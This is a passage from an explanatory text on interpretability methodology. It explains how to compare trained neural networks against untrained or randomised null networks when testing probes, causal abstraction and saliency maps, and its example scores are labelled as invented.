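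A positive result on an untrained network, such as a probe's success on film reviews, may reflect a real property of the data or the architecture and be misleading only if it is taken as evidence of learning.

#### Random layers that do useful work

Random layers can perform useful computations. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas kept a transformer's internal layers random and trained only its embedding layers, which turn symbols into vectors and the final vectors back into symbols. The resulting models could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, check whether brackets were balanced and recall associations. The trained embeddings encoded the problems so that computations already available in the random layers produced the right answers.

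These models have trained embeddings, and they perform tasks that a fully random network would fail. But they complicate the idea of a false positive. If a researcher finds steps of addition in the random layers of such a model, the model may add that way, even though training did not build those steps into the layers.

The same possibility arises when a researcher trains a probe or an alignment map on a completely random network. Like the embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's models, the probe or map is a trained part attached to random layers, and it may have learned to exploit a computation that those layers can perform. But the network doesn't use that computation when it runs normally, because its own embeddings and output layer were never trained to use it.

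## Design the comparison and read its result

A method can find something real in an untrained network and still mislead a researcher who takes it for something learned. What the comparison shows therefore depends on which network is compared with the trained one. A null network is one that, by construction, lacks the learned mechanism in question. The comparison has five steps:

1. State the claim, including which part of the network it is about.
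2. Choose a null network that lacks the claimed mechanism but keeps whatever else could produce the same result.
3. Run the same method on both networks, with the same data and the same tuning effort.
4. Repeat with several random seeds.
5. Report the difference between the networks and its uncertainty, as well as the trained network's own score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses and not to test them.

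### Choose a null that fits the claim

In an invented example, a linear probe predicts from a middle layer of a trained language model whether a film review is positive. Its accuracy is 0.86, compared with 0.50 for guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of the nulls in the table below, but all the scores are made up.

| Null | Question | Score | Gain of the trained network |
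|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training make sentiment easier to read? | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| One block reset, the rest trained | Does the result depend on what this block learned? | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons? | 0.86 | 0 |
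| Labels shuffled before training the probe | Are the activations related to sentiment at all? | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did later training add anything? | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The gain ranges from zero to 0.36, even though every row uses the same trained network with the same score. A researcher can cite the 0.11 gain as evidence that training made sentiment easier to read. The evidence that the layers work out the sentiment is a gain of only 0.02, because nearly all of the information was already in the embeddings.

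The geography experiment with Pythia-160M had a similar result. The trained embeddings beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations but showed no gain over controls with the same embeddings.

When a single block (a layer of a transformer) is reset, information can bypass it, so a small gain doesn't show that the block does nothing. Later blocks also receive activations unlike any they received in training, so a large gain may partly reflect that disruption.

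Rotating the activations can't change the result of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way. If R is the rotation, h the activations and u the probe's weights, then

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rh) = u \cdot h$$

This null is useful for methods that read neurons one at a time, such as the sign method of Nalagatla and colleagues. If such a method did equally well after a random rotation, its results could not depend on what particular neurons do.

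Researchers can shuffle the labels that the probe learns from, as in the table, or train the whole network on shuffled labels. Shuffling the probe's labels takes little compute, but it tests only whether the probe has found any relation. A network trained on shuffled labels may memorise its training examples, so it can reach high training accuracy without learning anything about the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that saliency maps for such a network should not highlight the features that matter to the original task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested this on handwritten digits with a method called integrated gradients. Maps from the "global" variants, which multiply by the input, still reflected the image, while maps from the "local" variants looked random.

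A partly trained checkpoint may already contain some of the mechanism, so it is a null only for what training added afterwards. It is a good choice when the claim links a mechanism to success on the task. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task at step 3,000, so a suitable checkpoint would come from before that step.

One can also randomise the hypothesis and leave the network unchanged. Nalagatla and colleagues take the best of thousands of numbers for each concept, so chance alone would produce scores above 0.5. To measure how far above, they ran the method on 100 random sets of 50 words in each trained model. The 95th percentile of the scores was between 0.63 and 0.65. A concept that scores higher than this is more than an arbitrary list of words, but only a comparison with untrained weights can show whether training is responsible for its score.

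Most of these nulls need no retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of them take no more compute than running the inputs through the network once.

### Use the same method and the same tuning

If a researcher spends a week tuning a method on the trained network and an hour on the null, the null's score will be too low and the gain too large. For one of Sutter and colleagues' untrained models, the alignment map fit only late in the map's own training, and suddenly, so stopping early would have falsely suggested a difference from the trained model.

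The same effort can lead to different final settings for each network. Activations in an untrained network can be much larger or smaller than in a trained one, so a learning rate that suits one may fail on the other. It is fairer to search the same range of settings for each network, choose among them on data kept separate from the final test, and use the same stopping rule.

Some IIA values in earlier experiments were the best of three or five runs. A researcher who reports the best of five runs for the trained network should also report the best of five for every null network.

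Methods that explain individual predictions involve further choices. Sarpong and Commey list five, including the reference input that a method compares with the real one (a black image, for instance) and the rule for what counts as an absent feature. They argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to these choices and that studies should report them. If the reference differs between the two networks, a difference between their attribution maps may come from the reference rather than from training.

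### Test the difference

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling. The researcher creates B null networks, runs the whole method on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

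The added 1s count the trained network itself. If it were no different from the nulls, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test is valid for any number of nulls, but with fewer than 19 it cannot reach the usual 5% level.

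To continue the invented example, suppose the researcher gives 20 copies of the model new random weights and trains a probe on each. They score between 0.70 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.75. None reaches 0.86, so

$$p = \frac{1 + 0}{20 + 1} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

If one copy had scored 0.87, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095.

The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. The trained network scores 0.36 above guessing but only 0.11 above the untrained copies, so more than two thirds of its apparent success requires no training. The main reported result should be the 0.11 gain, with an interval. If the untrained scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 and the test set contained 1,000 reviews, a rough 95% interval for the gain would run from 0.09 to 0.13.

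Testing many layers raises the same problem as the salmon study, since each extra test is another chance for a false positive. A simple correction for BERT's 12 layers divides the 5% level by 12, which gives about 0.0042, and a p-value that small needs at least 239 null networks. The probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100, so no single layer could have met that standard, however large its gain. A solution that needs fewer null networks is to take the best layer's score from each network, trained or not, and compare those scores in one test. The null networks then have as many chances as the trained network to get a high score by luck.

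The test also covers only one trained network. Showing that training on this task generally produces the mechanism requires testing several networks, each trained from different starting weights.

### Report three numbers for causal abstraction

For an algorithm fitted with distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher should report the network's accuracy without any intervention, its IIA, and the IIA of untrained networks under the same kind of map. These invented results for the equality task show why all three are needed:

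| Network and map | Accuracy | IIA | IIA, untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P, linear map | 99% | 96% | 54% |
| Network P, flexible map | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Network Q, linear map | 55% | 90% | 52% |

For network P, the linear map's 96% IIA is fairly good evidence of a learned algorithm. The flexible map's 99% is almost no evidence, because that map fits untrained networks almost as well. Someone who saw only the IIA column would still choose the flexible map.

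Network Q beats its null by a wide margin, so training has probably produced something that the map can use. But Q still doesn't implement the algorithm, because it gets almost half of the inputs wrong. IIA can exceed accuracy because interventions create internal states that no ordinary input produces. The researcher could look for a different algorithm that also predicts Q's mistakes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of input pairs and often from a search that involves chance. Training the map from several seeds shows how much the result depends on that chance. Resampling whole inputs is a safer way to measure sampling uncertainty than resampling pairs, because each input may appear in many pairs, so the pairs' results are not independent.

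### Disputes over randomised weights

Most of the debate about how to interpret such comparisons comes from research on saliency maps, especially the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that guided backpropagation failed. Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the network it explains, but dispute what the test can show.

#### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks even when the method responds to the weights. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map for a trained network will highlight the digit, and an untrained network may well respond most strongly to it too, in which case the two maps look alike although nothing is wrong with the method.

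In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks to which the same picture x could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The original test amounts to using only one natural task.

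Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network has to use an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability 0.5, and the network had to detect whether it was missing. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while those of an untrained network covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these tasks.

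The evidence is mostly example pictures judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. It doesn't show this for ordinary photographs, where the method may still give the same outline for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed.

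Their experiments also suggest that, for other methods, the comparison is most informative on inputs where a network with the mechanism and one without it should give clearly different results. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the words alone.

#### Noise and unchanged parts of the network

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) started from a contradiction. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, but it clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell.

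One cause is that noise passes the test easily. Structural similarity, a common measure for comparing maps, depends partly on whether two maps vary together within each small patch, and two maps of independent noise do not. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass.

The other cause is that randomising part of a network may change little. Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the output of ResNet-34, an image classifier, and the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. Much of the signal travels through connections that skip the layer. They approximate the network as

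$$f(x) \approx A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

where θ stands for the randomised weights and B(x) does not depend on them. A faithful map should keep the part that explains B, so a method that changes its map completely is describing the network less well.

Layers below the randomised ones also limit the change. If they don't respond to part of the picture, the layers above them can't either. If one region produces activations ten times as strong as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weaker region contributes more to a neuron with new random weights.

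The result can depend on how researchers process the maps. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the test only if researchers keep the signs of the scores.

The arguments about intact lower layers apply to partial randomisation but are much weaker when every weight is random. The argument about noise applies in both cases. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but that researchers shouldn't use the size of the change to rank methods that pass.

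They also object that a randomised network is unlike anything people would deploy, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. This is a fair complaint about a test meant to rank explanation methods. It matters less when the question is whether training produced a particular result, because answering that requires a comparison with a network that lacks the training.

#### Repairing the test

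*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the principle but changes the measurement. One version of its test samples repeatedly to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of how similar the maps are before and after randomisation.

The second version should rule out methods that output pure noise, since noise is about as complex before randomisation as after. It still can't show that the original map is correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise treats sensitivity to the weights as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It also describes SmoothGrad, a method that passes even though its maps of the randomised network still show noisy edges. A method can therefore pass even when part of its map comes from the picture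 alone.

### Several explanations can beat the same null

A significant difference from untrained networks rules out that the network learned nothing, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network learned. In one of the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on the task with six objects, the algorithm that the network had not learned still reached an IIA of about 75% with a linear map, compared with 100% for the one it had learned. If 20 untrained networks had scored between 50% and 60%, both algorithms would have beaten all 20 and got the same p-value, 1/21.

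In that case the direct comparison answers the question, because 100% is better than 75%, but often it won't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a question non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations answer it equally well, and it distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability.

Underspecification means that the explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the same data. It mostly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, though flexible alignment maps have a similar problem. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the alignment map to rotations. The researcher has to report that limit as an assumption, not a finding.

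A behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce it alone. The earlier network with two components, A and B, is an example. Swapping A and B leaves that network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike, including choosing the smallest circuit, can decide between them.

More interventions do help. Let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that correctly predict every result in a collection of tests μ. If a larger collection μ′ includes all of those tests, then

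$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu)$$

Adding a test can only rule out explanations. For example, setting A and B by hand ruled out the circuits that contained only one of them. In a large network, several explanations may remain after testing. An accurate report then gives all of them, for instance "either component is sufficient", rather than only the one the search happened to return.

A network may implement one particular algorithm even if the tests can't identify it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny this. But a researcher who wants to name that algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others.

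### What each outcome permits

A low score on the trained network is hard to interpret without a positive control, a network known to contain the mechanism. Researchers can build one by hand or train it to use a chosen algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did. If the method fails to find the mechanism in the control, a low score on the trained network is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

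These comparisons require the trained network to solve its task only if the claim is that the network implements an algorithm for that task. In the table, "high" means well above chance.

| Trained network | Untrained networks | What one can say | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near chance | Training produced what the method measures. | Whether other explanations do as well, and whether the network uses what the method found. For an algorithm, also whether the network's ordinary outputs match. |
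| High | High, but clearly lower | Training added the difference. The rest may come from the data, the architecture or the method. | Whether the gain survives a harder null, such as trained embeddings with random layers. |
| High | Equally high | The score is no evidence of learning. The network may still have learned the mechanism. | A simpler probe or map, or inputs on which learned and unlearned networks should differ. |
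| Near chance | Near chance | The method found no sign of the mechanism. | A positive control, to see whether the method could have found it. |
| Near chance, or clearly lower than untrained | High | Training made the pattern harder for this method to find. This does not show that the network lacks the mechanism. | Whether tuning was equal, and whether training pushed the activations so close together that the method can't separate them. |
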